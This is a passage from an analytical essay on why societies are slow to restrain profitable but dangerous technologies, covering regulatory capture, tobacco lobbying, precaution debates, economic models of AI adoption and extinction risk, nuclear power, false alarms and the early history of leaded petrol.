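Industries sometimes ask for regulation, which seems to conflict with the view that they block it. ProMarket (2022), a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, mentions Facebook's requests to be regulated and says that Hewlett Packard pushed for stricter environmental controls to raise its rivals' costs. The banks in the example would have a better motive, since a joint rule would protect them from a danger that neither can escape alone. Other firms offer a weak arrangement in the hope of avoiding a strong one. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* describes a 1989 planning document that showed tobacco companies knew their voluntary agreements did not work. The companies promoted the agreements anyway,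 partly to head off mandatory rules. A request for regulation is therefore weak evidence for or against the view unless we know whether the rule would reduce the firm's own sales.

Rich industries sometimes fail to block restraint. The 1998 settlement between American states and the tobacco companies closed three of the industry's research bodies. Hatchard, Fooks and Gilmore (2016), in *Standardised tobacco packaging*, counted 109 organisations, not including tobacco and packaging companies, that opposed plain cigarette packs in Britain between 2011 and 2013. Of these, 82 had financial ties to tobacco companies. Britain still introduced plain packs in 2016. But these defeats came decades after strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, and after smoking had been falling for years in both countries, so they do little to weaken the claim about when societies restrain a technology.

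A more serious difficulty is that political scientists have looked for the influence of money on American policy and mostly failed to find it. Pierson reviews this work, including a large study of lobbying that found "virtually no linkage" between a group's resources and the outcome. Another study found that American business was not especially successful even when united on an issue that had reached the political agenda. Pierson replies that these researchers studied the wrong conflicts, because people rarely start a public battle they expect to lose. Open battles therefore tend to be between evenly matched sides, and a study of them will find that neither side has much advantage.

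That is a good reply, but it allows a believer in business power to treat a lobbying campaign as evidence of power and the absence of one as evidence of even greater power. Stigler's theory is similarly hard to disprove, because he called rules that hurt an industry exceptional and said that the theory explained them too. After the event, almost anyone can describe a lax rule as capture and a strict one as a way to keep out competitors. A critic of Stigler argues in ProMarket that it nearly always matters whether regulators believe a rule will do good, and that researchers should ask where those beliefs come from.

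A claim of capture is much more convincing if it predicts the rule from who stands to gain, as Stigler did with lorries. Even then, the results can be poor. When he used an occupation's size and concentration in cities to predict when states would license it, more than half of his estimates were not statistically significant.

### Telling interest from inattention

The influence of those who profit is hard to separate from public inattention because it can cause that inattention. If a company pays for reassuring research and voters then stop worrying, a survey will find an unworried public. The European Environment Agency's 2001 preface says that misplaced certainty about the absence of harm did much to delay action in most of its cases, even though it ranks political will above trusted information. Both could be true if the people who profited supplied the certainty. The order of events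 would then help distinguish the explanations, since if the political view is right, the company's campaign should come before the public stops worrying.

Companies' internal documents are probably the best evidence. If prosperity makes everyone less attentive, managers should sound as relaxed in internal memos as in public. Tobacco company managers sounded less relaxed in their memos, so inattention is a poor explanation of the companies' conduct, though it may still explain why so many other people believed them.

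Comparing countries that make a product with countries that only import it would also help. Users in both see much the same benefits, so if those benefits dull attention, the importing countries should be no quicker to act. If producers' profits are the obstacle, the importing countries should usually act first. The comparison is imperfect because importers and distributors make money too, though they have no factories to lose.

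If producers block restraint to protect their profits, resistance to a limit should weaken when the main producers find a substitute they can sell at a profit. The old product is still as useful as before, so people who judge its danger by its benefits have no reason to become more worried. If resistance nevertheless collapses within a year or two, the producers' interests were probably sustaining it.

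## The view that going ahead is often reasonable

A minister who allows a dangerous technology may have paid close attention and be independent of its makers. The gains may be large and the warning weak, and nobody can tell at the time which warnings will turn out to be true. Suppose officials face ten technologies, each with a 10% chance of being dangerous. Each brings benefits worth 20, and a dangerous one also does harm worth 100. If officials allow all ten, they can expect benefits of 200 and harm of 100, so allowing them is a good policy. But it produces one disaster on average, and a historian of that disaster will find a warning that officials set aside. If the harm were worth 300, allowing all ten would be a mistake, so the argument does not justify every delay in restraining a technology.

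The European Environment Agency's finding that governments have rarely acted on false alarms is weaker evidence against this view than it seems. The agency looked for false alarms that led to restrictions, so it left out those that officials sensibly ignored. It would also have missed any harmless technology banned so early that nobody learned it was harmless.

Early rules can also aim at the wrong danger. When steam railways were new, some people warned that a passing locomotive would stop cows grazing and hens laying, but governments ended up regulating railway rates and the safety of railway workers. Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* recounts this history and concludes that rules should address a technology's tangible effects rather than the technology itself. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) makes a related case against trying to write laws that anticipate new technology.

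Old fears that now look silly are not representative of warnings in general, though. The doctors who objected to leaded petrol in the 1920s correctly identified the danger from the start. The Brookings essay also said that research on human-like AI was not advancing as fast as people feared, but later progress has made that claim out of date.

### Trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky gave the best-known defence of learning about dangers by running into them. In *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter he wrote days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he attacked the idea that nobody should try anything new without a guarantee against mistakes. He thought the steam engine would never have passed such a test. First models are rarely reliable, and engineers find the faults by running them. If caution prevents a first generation of machines, the designers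 of a second have nothing to learn from.

Wildavsky also thought that studying a product was a poor substitute for using it. To prove that a product is harmless, researchers have to rule out every harm they can imagine, and far more things might go wrong than actually do. Money spent guarding against all of them is no longer available when something unexpected happens. He called the capacity to recover from unexpected trouble "resilience" and contrasted it with "anticipation", the prevention of trouble.

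Aaron Wildavsky wanted a balance between anticipating dangers and building the resilience to recover from them. He said he would limit nuclear power if it looked likely to dominate the energy supply, because a country with several sources of energy can cope when one fails. In his 1988 book *Searching for Safety*, reviewed in Short's *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (1990), he preferred anticipation only where people can predict the danger well and know what to do about it.

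Wildavsky noticed that life kept getting safer even as new hazards appeared, and inferred that the safety benefits of new things must outweigh their dangers. Short thinks this goes too far, because many "new" hazards are old ones that scientists have only just discovered, and people are healthier partly because governments monitored public health more actively than Wildavsky would seem to allow. Short also objects that the people harmed by an error are often not the people who benefit from the trial. He points out that lawsuits, which Wildavsky favoured as a response to harm, have done little to deter companies from causing injuries that stay hidden for years.

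### When caution is risky too

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) raised a different objection to precaution. He argued that a rule forbidding every step that might do serious harm until somebody proves it safe would forbid all the options, including doing nothing. Long testing protects patients from bad drugs but keeps good ones from people who need them. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. When the US Environmental Protection Agency tried to ban asbestos, the substitutes also carried risks. According to a summary by Contemporary Thinkers, Wildavsky similarly argued that banning a chemical with a small, well-known toxicity may lead manufacturers to use one about which much less is known.

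Sunstein's example of arsenic in American drinking water shows how hard the choice can be even with good data. Cutting the limit from 50 parts per billion to 10 would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as five lives a year or more than a hundred, so each life saved would cost between about $2 million and $40 million. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency worried that higher water bills would drive some people to private wells with more arsenic in them.

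This objection is strong against a rule that puts the whole burden of proof on makers whenever anyone raises a plausible danger, but it has much less force against the weaker version in the European collections. Sunstein himself calls such versions sensible and suggests matching the response to the evidence: weak evidence might justify more research, somewhat stronger evidence a public warning, and even stronger evidence a limit. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, argues that weak precaution is compatible with a weak principle in favour of innovation, provided regulators take into account what is lost when they wrongly block a technology.

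Sunstein argues that people like strong precaution because they dislike losing what they have more than they like gaining something of the same value. They therefore worry about the harm a new technology might do and overlook benefits they have never had. Once millions of people use the technology, giving it up becomes a loss too. If he is right, the dislike of losses that favours caution before a technology spreads should favour keeping it afterwards, whatever the evidence about its dangers.

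Sometimes nobody can put a probability on the danger. One response is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. But Sunstein (2024) notes in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* that using this rule to eliminate the worst outcomes of AI would also give up extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. He proposes asking how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and how much people lose by avoiding it. Suppose one option could turn out anywhere between −5 and 10, and another between −6 and 15. Choosing the first makes sense if the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death, but perhaps not if it is a minor expense.

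### What quiet years show

Where people can put rough numbers on a danger, they can also calculate how much a quiet record should reassure them. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a technology is dangerous, and a dangerous one has a 5% chance of causing a disaster in any year. The chance that a dangerous technology gets through ten years without a disaster is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A safe one always does. After ten quiet years, the probability that the technology is dangerous is therefore

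(0.1 × 0.60) / (0.1 × 0.60 + 0.9) ≈ 6%.

After twenty years without incident, it is about 4%. So a government that relaxes as a technology's record lengthens may be drawing the right conclusion from that record, without being swayed by a liking for the technology or forgetting its dangers.

But suppose the harm takes twenty years to appear. A dangerous technology would look exactly like a safe one until then, so the probability of danger would still be 10% after twenty years. In 1925, defenders of leaded petrol cited a much shorter record, 27 months of use without visible poisoning.

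Years without a disaster can also be misleading if the danger grows as the technology becomes more capable. In the right-hand half of the table, the yearly chance of disaster from a dangerous technology starts at 0.5% and rises by a fifth every year.

| Quiet years so far | Constant danger: chance it is dangerous | Chance of disaster next year | Growing danger: chance it is dangerous | Chance of disaster next year |
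|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.50% | 10% | 0.05% |
| 10 | 6.2% | 0.31% | 8.9% | 0.27% |
| 20 | 3.8% | 0.19% | 4.0% | 0.77% |

After twenty years without a disaster, people are about equally confident that the technology is safe whether the danger is constant or growing, and in both cases they have updated correctly. But if the danger is growing, a disaster in the coming year is about fifteen times as likely as it was at the start. The size of the possible disaster also matters. Even if the danger is constant, when ten times as many people use the technology after twenty years, the expected harm is nearly four times what it was in the first year.

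### How fast to adopt a powerful technology

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman used this kind of updating in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023) to work out how quickly a society should adopt a technology that might prove disastrous. They imagine an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology might turn out to have very harmful uses. If it does, it damages every sector using it, in proportion to how powerful it has become, and some of those sectors can't switch back.

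In this model, the best policy is to start with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and add others as years pass without one. In their main example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% initial chance that a disaster is coming and, if it is, an average wait of 20 years. A disaster would do damage worth one to five times a sector's output, and half the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop using it. If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, ideal adoption under their formula is only about 3% of sectors after 20 years, 29% after 30 and 78% after 40.

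If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year instead, the ideal share after 40 years falls to about 30%, and full adoption takes almost 60 years. Faster improvement makes slower adoption ideal, even though a better technology seems worth having sooner, because a year's delay gives up only one year's gain, whereas irreversible damage continues for ever and grows with the technology's power. At the paper's 4% discount rate, a permanent loss that starts at 1 a year is worth about 71 today if it grows by 2.6% a year, and 500 if it grows by 3.8%.

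Firms in the model still adopt the technology too quickly, even though they know everything the planner knows, because each firm weighs its own gain against only the part of the damage it would bear. Sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-made disinformation, which might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. A tax at the same rate in every sector would slow adoption but not correct the order, so they suggest that it may help to keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date. The ideal tax they calculate for each sector eventually falls to zero only if people learn about the danger faster than the technology's power grows, so a long period without serious harm is not always a reason to relax the rules.

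These results depend on some generous assumptions, including that the technology improves at the same rate whether or not anyone uses it. In practice, sales often pay for improvements, so waiting can slow them. Acemoglu and Lensman also admit that nobody knows the true values of their main parameters, and that faster adoption might be best if rules could prevent misuse.

Even so, the model is a useful description of reasonable behaviour, in which limits are strictest at the start and loosen as evidence of safety builds up. Lead and asbestos were widely used long before they were seriously limited, so the model is a better defence of relaxing old rules than of the way those industries grew.

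### When use is the only test

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people discover the danger just by waiting. The economist Joshua Gans thinks that with many technologies, people discover the danger only by using them. In his 2024 paper *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, the chance of discovering a hidden danger depends on how widely people have adopted the technology.

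To illustrate his reasoning, suppose full use of a technology brings benefits of 10 a year but has a 30% chance of also doing damage of 35 a year. On average, the first year loses 0.5 (10 minus 30% of 35), so a planner who expected to learn nothing would refuse. But if full use is certain to reveal any danger within the year, the planner can then withdraw a harmful technology and keep a safe one. The second year is then worth 7 on average (70% of 10), which makes the average gain over the two years 6.5.

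If nobody can withdraw the technology once it is in use, full adoption loses 0.5 in both years. Introducing it at half scale gains about 1.1, because this has an even chance of revealing the danger while half the economy can still stay out. If laboratory tests were certain to reveal the danger in the first year, waiting for the results would be the best choice, with an average gain of 7.

The disagreement is largely about whether studying a technology can reveal what people would learn by using it. Gans thinks laboratory tests work well for drugs and building materials, which behave much the same way outside the laboratory, but less well when the harm depends on how people change their behaviour, as with a new social media algorithm or students' use of AI. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a middle course in which a regulator can require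 a limited trial of an AI system and use the results to decide whether to release or withdraw it.

Gans's argument doesn't fit latent harm well, because his planner learns from the first period before the second begins. If the asbestos industry had grown twice as fast, more workers would have been exposed, but employers would still have seen no disease for at least ten years. His case for faster adoption is also strongest when people can reverse it, and adoption may become harder to reverse during a boom. Like Collingridge, he notes that competition can narrow development to a few designs, which may leave no good alternative when harm appears.

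### Growth against survival

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones weighs economic growth against the risk of human extinction. He supposes that advanced AI would raise consumption by 10% a year, with a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. He estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about six times what a person consumes in a year. An extra year of AI therefore brings an expected loss of 6% of a year's consumption (1% of six years' consumption) and a gain of 10%, so it is worth the risk.

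As people get richer, they value another year of life more and another purchase less, so they should stop once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. If each doubling of consumption makes people better off by the same amount, they reach that point after 40 years, when they are 55 times richer and have accepted a total chance of extinction of about one in three. If well-being instead has an upper limit, as economists often assume, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have accepted a 4% chance of extinction.

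If the yearly risk were 2% instead of 1%, people should never start, since the loss would be 12%. Jones says he made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off. Nobody can confidently tell a 1% risk from a 2% one, so the model shows that a case for going ahead can be overturned by a difference in risk too small to detect reliably.

The main exception is longer life. If AI could cure cancer and heart disease, people would be trading one risk of death for another, and extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra purchases do. Jones (2025) calculates that even quite cautious people might accept a 25% chance of extinction to halve death rates.

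Besides going ahead or stopping, a government can pay to make the technology safer. At the usual American valuation of $10 million for a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than a year's national income per head. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified in most of his scenarios, even when he ignores future generations. Gilson (2026) reports that across ten million simulations, the best amount to spend averaged slightly more than 8% of GDP, though in about a third of them it was zero because the risk was negligible or the spending wouldn't have worked.

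Jones's model also implies that people on low incomes have the best reason to take risks, and that the more a technology enriches its users, the less risk they should accept for further gains. A rich society that keeps delaying limits because the benefits are still growing therefore can't easily defend itself with his argument, unless those benefits include longer lives.

### Where the argument works

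Going ahead is easiest to defend when harm appears quickly, people can reverse the decision, and the danger does not reach everyone at once. Suppose fifty cities buy several makes of bus, and one make starts catching fire. The cities that own it can take it off the road within days, and the others can learn from the fires. Requiring years of evidence that a new bus is safe before any city could buy it would probably do more harm than it prevented.

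Asbestos disease appeared after it was too late to undo the workers' exposure. CFCs spread through the whole atmosphere, so no country could avoid the effects by not using them. Banking crises become visible quickly, but they are rare and can hit most lenders at once. Governments can repeal a bad banking law but cannot reverse the losses from a crash. Deciding whether the growth from looser finance is worth some crises requires comparing measured gains and losses.

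Before the Three Mile Island accident, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) had already accepted in *The Prophylactic Presidency* that if the slightest error could spread through a whole system and cause a catastrophe, people would have to anticipate the troubles they could not recover from. Trial and error depends on somebody surviving the error and having an alternative to turn to.

On this view, waiting to restrict a technology is reasonable only while the evidence of harm is weak. A government that allowed asbestos in the 1880s could reasonably say that it knew of no great danger. By the 1960s the evidence was much stronger, and a government that still allowed asbestos needed a different defence, such as the lack of a safe substitute for a particular use.

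## The view that societies restrain technology more often than is claimed

Governments and scientists have held back several technologies that promised large gains, sometimes before the technology had hurt anyone. If such cases are common, it is false that societies rarely restrain a technology while its benefits are accumulating, and leaded petrol and asbestos may be famous partly because they are unusual.

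AI Impacts, a research group that mostly studies the future of artificial intelligence, looked for cases where somebody could have gained a great deal from a technology but held off because of harm that would fall mainly on others. Its *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) is part of a series on such cases. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) reviews three of them: nuclear power, solar geoengineering and the deliberate infection of volunteers in vaccine trials. The value at stake ranged from hundreds of billions to trillions of dollars.

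Korzekwa also notes that although society as a whole would have gained in these cases, it is often unclear who could have collected the gain, so the real temptation may have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion. This is the main reason to doubt that the cases show strong restraint. And because the claim that societies rarely restrain a technology while its benefits are accumulating concerns benefits people already have, a case is strong evidence against it only if many people, or an organised group, were already benefiting when the limit was imposed.

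### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is the hardest case to reconcile with the claim. France expanded it after the 1973 oil crisis without a parliamentary debate and now gets about 70% of its electricity from reactors. Other rich countries with the same technology made new plants very hard to build or shut down working ones.

| Country | Limit | Were reactors already supplying power? | Disaster or slump shortly before? |
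|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Stricter safety rules from about 1970 | Yes, a small share | No |
| Austria | 1978 vote against opening its first plant | No | No |
| Italy | 1987 referendum | Yes | Chernobyl, 1986 |
| Germany | Slow phase-out, decided between 1998 and 2005 | Yes | No |
| Germany | Full phase-out, 2011 | Yes | Fukushima, 2011 |

American reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. AI Impacts attributes this to increasingly strict safety rules, especially rules that changed while a plant was under construction. According to Korzekwa, reactors had been getting cheaper, as new technologies usually do, until about 1970. That trend ended almost a decade before the accident at Three Mile Island, during a boom. By 1974 American utilities had 191 reactors under construction, on order or planned. An industry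 with that much business was surely an organised group with visible benefits, but it did not stop the rules.

The rules were only part of the reason the boom ended. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, describe how quickly the orders collapsed. By September 1974 utilities had delayed 57 of the 191 projects by a year or more. Fourteen months later they had deferred 122 and cancelled nine. Higher oil prices had drained their cash, inflation had raised the cost of borrowing, and a slump had slowed the growth in electricity demand below their forecasts. They also cut back on coal plants, but they cut reactors more because those cost more to build.

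The United States tightened its rules in good years, which counts against the claim, but reactor construction collapsed during a slump, as the claim would predict. The Three Mile Island accident came too late to explain either change.

How much of nuclear power's decline was restraint depends on why reactors became so expensive, because a technology that fails on cost alone has not been restrained. The New Atlantis' *A Nuclear Renaissance?* attributes the American decline mainly to "unfavorable economics and poor regulation", and less to public fear. AIER blames both the technology's complexity and government policy, but notes that the industry has also received subsidies, which are hard to reconcile with restraint. Pielke, in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, points to federal rules that treat gas and nuclear plants differently. American gas generation has more than tripled since 2000,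 while nuclear generation has stayed flat.

Recent projects don't settle the matter. Alvarez & Marsal's *The New Nuclear Delivery Model* (2026) reports that two new reactors at Plant Vogtle in Georgia cost nearly $35 billion against an estimate of $14 billion, and started operating about seven years late. The price of Hinkley Point C in England has roughly doubled after inflation, and the project has had more than 7,000 design changes. Some of the extra cost of modern reactors comes from safety. The Cato Institute (2025) describes how designers added systems to contain a melted core and, after the attacks of September 2001, shells that could withstand an aircraft strike, all of which made the plants bigger and more complex. But a country that has built almost no reactors for decades has also lost the expertise to build them cheaply, and the effects of rules and inexperience are hard to separate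 when the rules helped cause the inexperience.

AI Impacts tried to estimate what the United States loses by restricting nuclear power. It assumed that under better rules nuclear electricity could cost $20 less per megawatt-hour than electricity from coal. If a fifth of American electricity, about 800 million megawatt-hours a year, moved from coal to nuclear, the country would save $16 billion a year and avoid about 20,000 early deaths from air pollution. On the same assumptions nuclear power would cost about as much as gas, so replacing gas instead would save almost no money and avoid about 2,000 early deaths. Coal's share of American electricity fell from 45% in 2010 to 20% in 2022, so gas is increasingly the fairer comparison. These gains are also forecasts rather than visible benefits, because nobody built reactors that cheap.

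Germany is a clearer test because its plants already existed and people were using the power. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens, in office from 1998 to 2005, decided to phase out nuclear power slowly, though no recent disaster or slump had prompted it. Angela Merkel's government reversed that decision, then ordered a full exit after the 2011 meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan. The exit went ahead even after Russia's invasion of Ukraine cut off much of Germany's gas, and the last reactors closed after a short delay, in April 2023. The original phase-out is the only limit in the table that a government placed on a large working fleet in a quiet period, and it was reversed, then revived only after a disaster.

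The closures were costly. AI Impacts cites an estimate by the economists Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha that shutting half the German plants added $1.6 billion a year in operating costs, $1.8 billion in climate damage and 1,100 early deaths from air pollution, against a gain of $0.2 billion from less waste and a lower risk of accidents. Valued at the usual $10 million per life, the deaths come to $11 billion a year, about three times the other two costs together.

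Accidents mattered more in Italy, where voters rejected nuclear power in 1987, after Chernobyl. The country had shut all four of its plants by 1990. A government elected in 2008 planned new reactors, calling the shutdown a mistake that had cost more than €50 billion, but 94% of voters rejected the plan after Fukushima. In both countries the accident had happened abroad, and the Japanese government has confirmed only one death from radiation at Fukushima. No such accident prompted Austria's voters, who narrowly refused to let a finished plant open in November 1978, four months before Three Mile Island.

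These limits may have been possible partly because consumers could hardly see what they were losing. Electricity from a reactor is no different from electricity from coal, and a household whose supplier stops building reactors still has light. Cleaner air is a large benefit, but nobody can name the people it saves. A defender of the claim cannot explain the limits simply by noting that coal was a substitute from the start, because leaded petrol also had one, the alcohol additive, and governments still left leaded petrol on sale for decades.

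Pressure to loosen the American rules has since grown. In May 2025 the White House ordered a reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors. Guerra and Khlaaf object that supporters justify such changes with a supposed AI arms race, and they warn that a politicised regulator will tolerate more radiation risk.

### Limits on technologies that few people were using

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts' case study of geoengineering (2023) puts its direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and its global benefit at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. No large country does it. Most climate scientists oppose even research, which makes funding scarce, and environmental groups campaign against particular experiments. Korzekwa points out that one objection to the experiments is that nobody has shown the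 method to be safe, although it would be hard to show this without experiments.

The scientists' taboo was powerful but fragile. After Paul Crutzen, an influential climate scientist, published a paper on solar geoengineering in 2006, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold within two years. Still, nobody has ever benefited from the technology, so holding back has taken nothing away from anyone. Korzekwa isn't surprised that governments have yet to use it, since warming is not yet very expensive, but the lack of research is harder to explain.

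In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, instead of waiting for them to catch the disease. The first such trial of a Covid vaccine came only after regulators had approved several vaccines based on ordinary trials. Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites an estimate that earlier challenge trials would have brought approval forward by one to eight months and saved between 720,000 and 5.76 million years of life. Undark's *Mixed Lessons from Intentionally Infecting People with Covid-19* (2025) reports that sceptics still doubt such trials are worth the risks to healthy people.

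Here millions of people could have benefited, but they had no vaccine to lose and could not know which of them would die in the extra months. The vaccine makers were well organised but had little reason to push, because demand would still be there a month or two later. Ethics committees held to a norm that had developed after earlier abuses in medical research, and no group with much at stake challenged them.

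Biologists paused some of their own experiments before anyone had a product to sell. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford University asked colleagues around the world to stop certain work that combined DNA from different organisms, in case it created dangerous microbes. The pause lasted until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar in California replaced it with rules for containing the experiments. It delayed researchers by several months in a competitive field, so it was real restraint. But the first medicine made with the technique, human insulin, went on sale only in 1982.

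Human reproductive cloning had even fewer defenders, with no clinic offering it and no industry depending on it. Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in February 1997, and within a few years many countries, including Britain in 2001, had banned the cloning of people.

The United States banned civil supersonic flights over land in 1973, nearly three years before Concorde carried its first paying passengers. Supersonic flight already had powerful backers, including aircraft makers and the British and French governments. The harm was also unusually easy to notice, since everyone under the flight path would hear the sonic boom.

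European policy on genetically modified crops fits the original claim surprisingly well, because the European Union restricted cultivation, from which few Europeans were benefiting. It approved no new genetically modified crops between late 1998 and 2004, and in 2015 it let member states ban growing them, which more than half did. American farmers were already planting these crops on a huge scale, but European farmers had barely started, and European shoppers could see no gain in price or taste. The EU kept importing large quantities of genetically modified soya, which its livestock farmers, an organised group, relied on for feed.

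These cases count against the fatalistic reading of Collingridge, because people sometimes manage to limit a technology early, while doing so is still easy, even when they know little about its dangers. But the cases are poor evidence that societies will limit a technology once millions of people rely on it.

### Whether growing wealth brings restraint

Economists have a more general reason to expect restraint. As people get richer, extra consumption becomes worth less to them compared with staying alive, which is also why people in Jones's model of AI stop taking risks once they are rich enough. If each doubling of income makes a person better off by the same amount, giving up $1,000 a year for a safety measure reduces the well-being of someone with an income of $10,000 about ten times as much as that of someone with $100,000. *Life and Growth* (Jones, 2016) shows that the best rate of consumption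 growth may therefore be well below the fastest possible.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, apply this to technologies that could destroy civilisation. In their model, technology sets a maximum level of consumption, *A*, and society allows itself a fraction of it, *x*. Consumption is therefore *Ax*. The yearly risk of catastrophe is proportional to

*A*^α × *x*^β, where β is greater than α.

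If α = 1, β = 2 and technology doubles, a society that uses all of it doubles both its consumption and its risk. One that uses 70% of it consumes 40% more than before at slightly less risk, since 2 × 0.7² is 0.98. One that uses half keeps its old consumption and halves its risk. A poor society will tend to choose the first option, because it badly needs the consumption, and a rich one will move towards the others. As a society grows richer, its risk can therefore rise and later fall, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve.

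The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that β exceeds α. If α were 2 and β were 1, a society whose technology had doubled could keep the risk constant only by using a quarter of it, which would halve its consumption.

Even if its assumptions hold, the model does not predict early restraint. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that while people are poor and the future looks less valuable, it is best to adopt risky technologies as they arrive. Their newer version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is usually above zero and may be high, partly because growth brings forward the time when people will pay for safety. That is an argument for late restraint, though for a different reason from the original claim's.

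Both versions also assume a planner who chooses for everyone. In a discussion of the earlier draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter quotes the AI researcher Carl Shulman, who objects that real policy does not come from one collective, rational decision. A rich society might want more safety and still fail to get it because firms and countries are competing. According to a summary of his paper *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that the early draft treated consumption as the source of risk, whereas the most worrying dangers seem to come from technology itself. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think their current model avoids this criticism because it makes risk depend directly on technology.

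People also have to know about a danger before they will give anything up to avoid it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) makes this point about advanced AI, whose goals might become fixed before anyone recognised the risk.

Countries' spending shows some signs of the wealth effect. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) mentions the rising share of spending that goes to health and the sharp growth in alternative energy research. During the Covid pandemic, Jones calculates, the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. But health care mostly benefits the people who receive it, and Covid was already killing people when the restrictions began, so neither shows that wealth makes a country quicker to limit a profitable product whose harm is uncertain or distant. The effect also works over decades, so a country could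 grow steadily more cautious and still put off each limit until a boom had ended.

### How often restraint is a mistake

If governments often restrain technologies, some of that restraint should turn out to have been unnecessary. The European Environment Agency's 2013 review examined such false alarms, which were missing from the first volume because its editors had asked industry representatives for examples and received no suitable ones.

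For the review, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts, and found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. They counted a case as genuine only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the risk was not there. They sorted the rest by why the label did not fit:

- About a third were real risks, such as acid rain.
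- In another third the evidence was still uncertain or in dispute, as with mobile phones and brain tumours.
- Some alarms had led to no regulation, such as the supposed link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism.
- Some critics had looked at only one of several dangers. Hansen and Tickner put nuclear power here, because critics had left out its waste and its cost.
- In other cases, removing one risk could have created another. A ban on nitrites in bacon might have prevented some cancers but caused more botulism.

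Only four cases in the review passed, and just two of those were mistaken restraints on technology. These were American warning labels on saccharin, a sweetener, and official reluctance to allow the irradiation of food to kill germs. The other two were programmes of action: the vaccination of 40 million Americans in 1976 against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and a decision to plant extra maize in 1971 for fear of a crop disease.

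That number is weak evidence of how often precaution goes wrong. The review measured how many of the 88 complaints, mostly taken from a few books, held up. The test was also lopsided, because it counted no uncertain case as a false alarm. If Hansen and Tickner had required high confidence of harm before calling a restriction justified, only about a third of the cases would have qualified. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, thinks even that third is too large. He found that Hansen and Tickner, in an earlier version of the review, had labelled risks as real based on deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions or on statistical associations that might not be causal.

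Resources for the Future's *True Warnings and False Alarms* describes a better sample, used by the sociologist Allan Mazur. It consists of 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971 that another researcher had listed in 1977, before many of the answers were known. Mazur judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken. Warnings that began with ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were right more often than those from government agents or campaign groups. He counted warnings whether or not anyone acted on them, so the 13 mistaken ones may have led to few mistaken restrictions. A natural next step would be to check how many of the 18 valid warnings led to limits while the product was still selling well.

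Critics of precaution also argue that restraint can cause deaths that nobody counts. The risk analyst John Graham argued that the halt in American reactor building left the country deeply dependent on fossil fuels. Hansen and Tickner reply by discussing accidents, waste and the price of nuclear electricity, but they do not estimate how many people died from the smoke of the coal that utilities burned instead. Under their definition, such deaths could not make the halt a false alarm, because reactors do carry some risk. A history of ignored warnings would probably attribute those deaths to coal, if it included them at all.

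## Whether the harms of leaded petrol and asbestos were unseen or contested

Leaded petrol and asbestos stayed on sale for decades after competent people had warned about them. The public may have lost sight of the danger, the makers may have blocked restrictions, or officials may not have known enough to act. Historians can test these explanations unusually well because government archives hold much of the private correspondence about lead, and lawsuits opened many of the asbestos companies' files.

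### How leaded petrol reached the market

Charles Kettering, who led research at General Motors, reckoned that cars used only about 5% of the energy in their petrol, according to the US Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925) on leaded petrol. Compressing the mixture of petrol and air harder before lighting it improved engines' performance, but also caused a knocking noise that worried drivers and could damage the motor. The Conversation's *A century of tragedy* (2021) recounts that on 9 December 1921, researchers at a General Motors laboratory in Ohio found that tetraethyl lead made a test engine run more quietly and with more power. Three cubic centimetres were enough to treat a gallon of petrol. The new petrol went on sale in February 1923 as "Ethyl", a name that kept the word "lead" out of the advertising.

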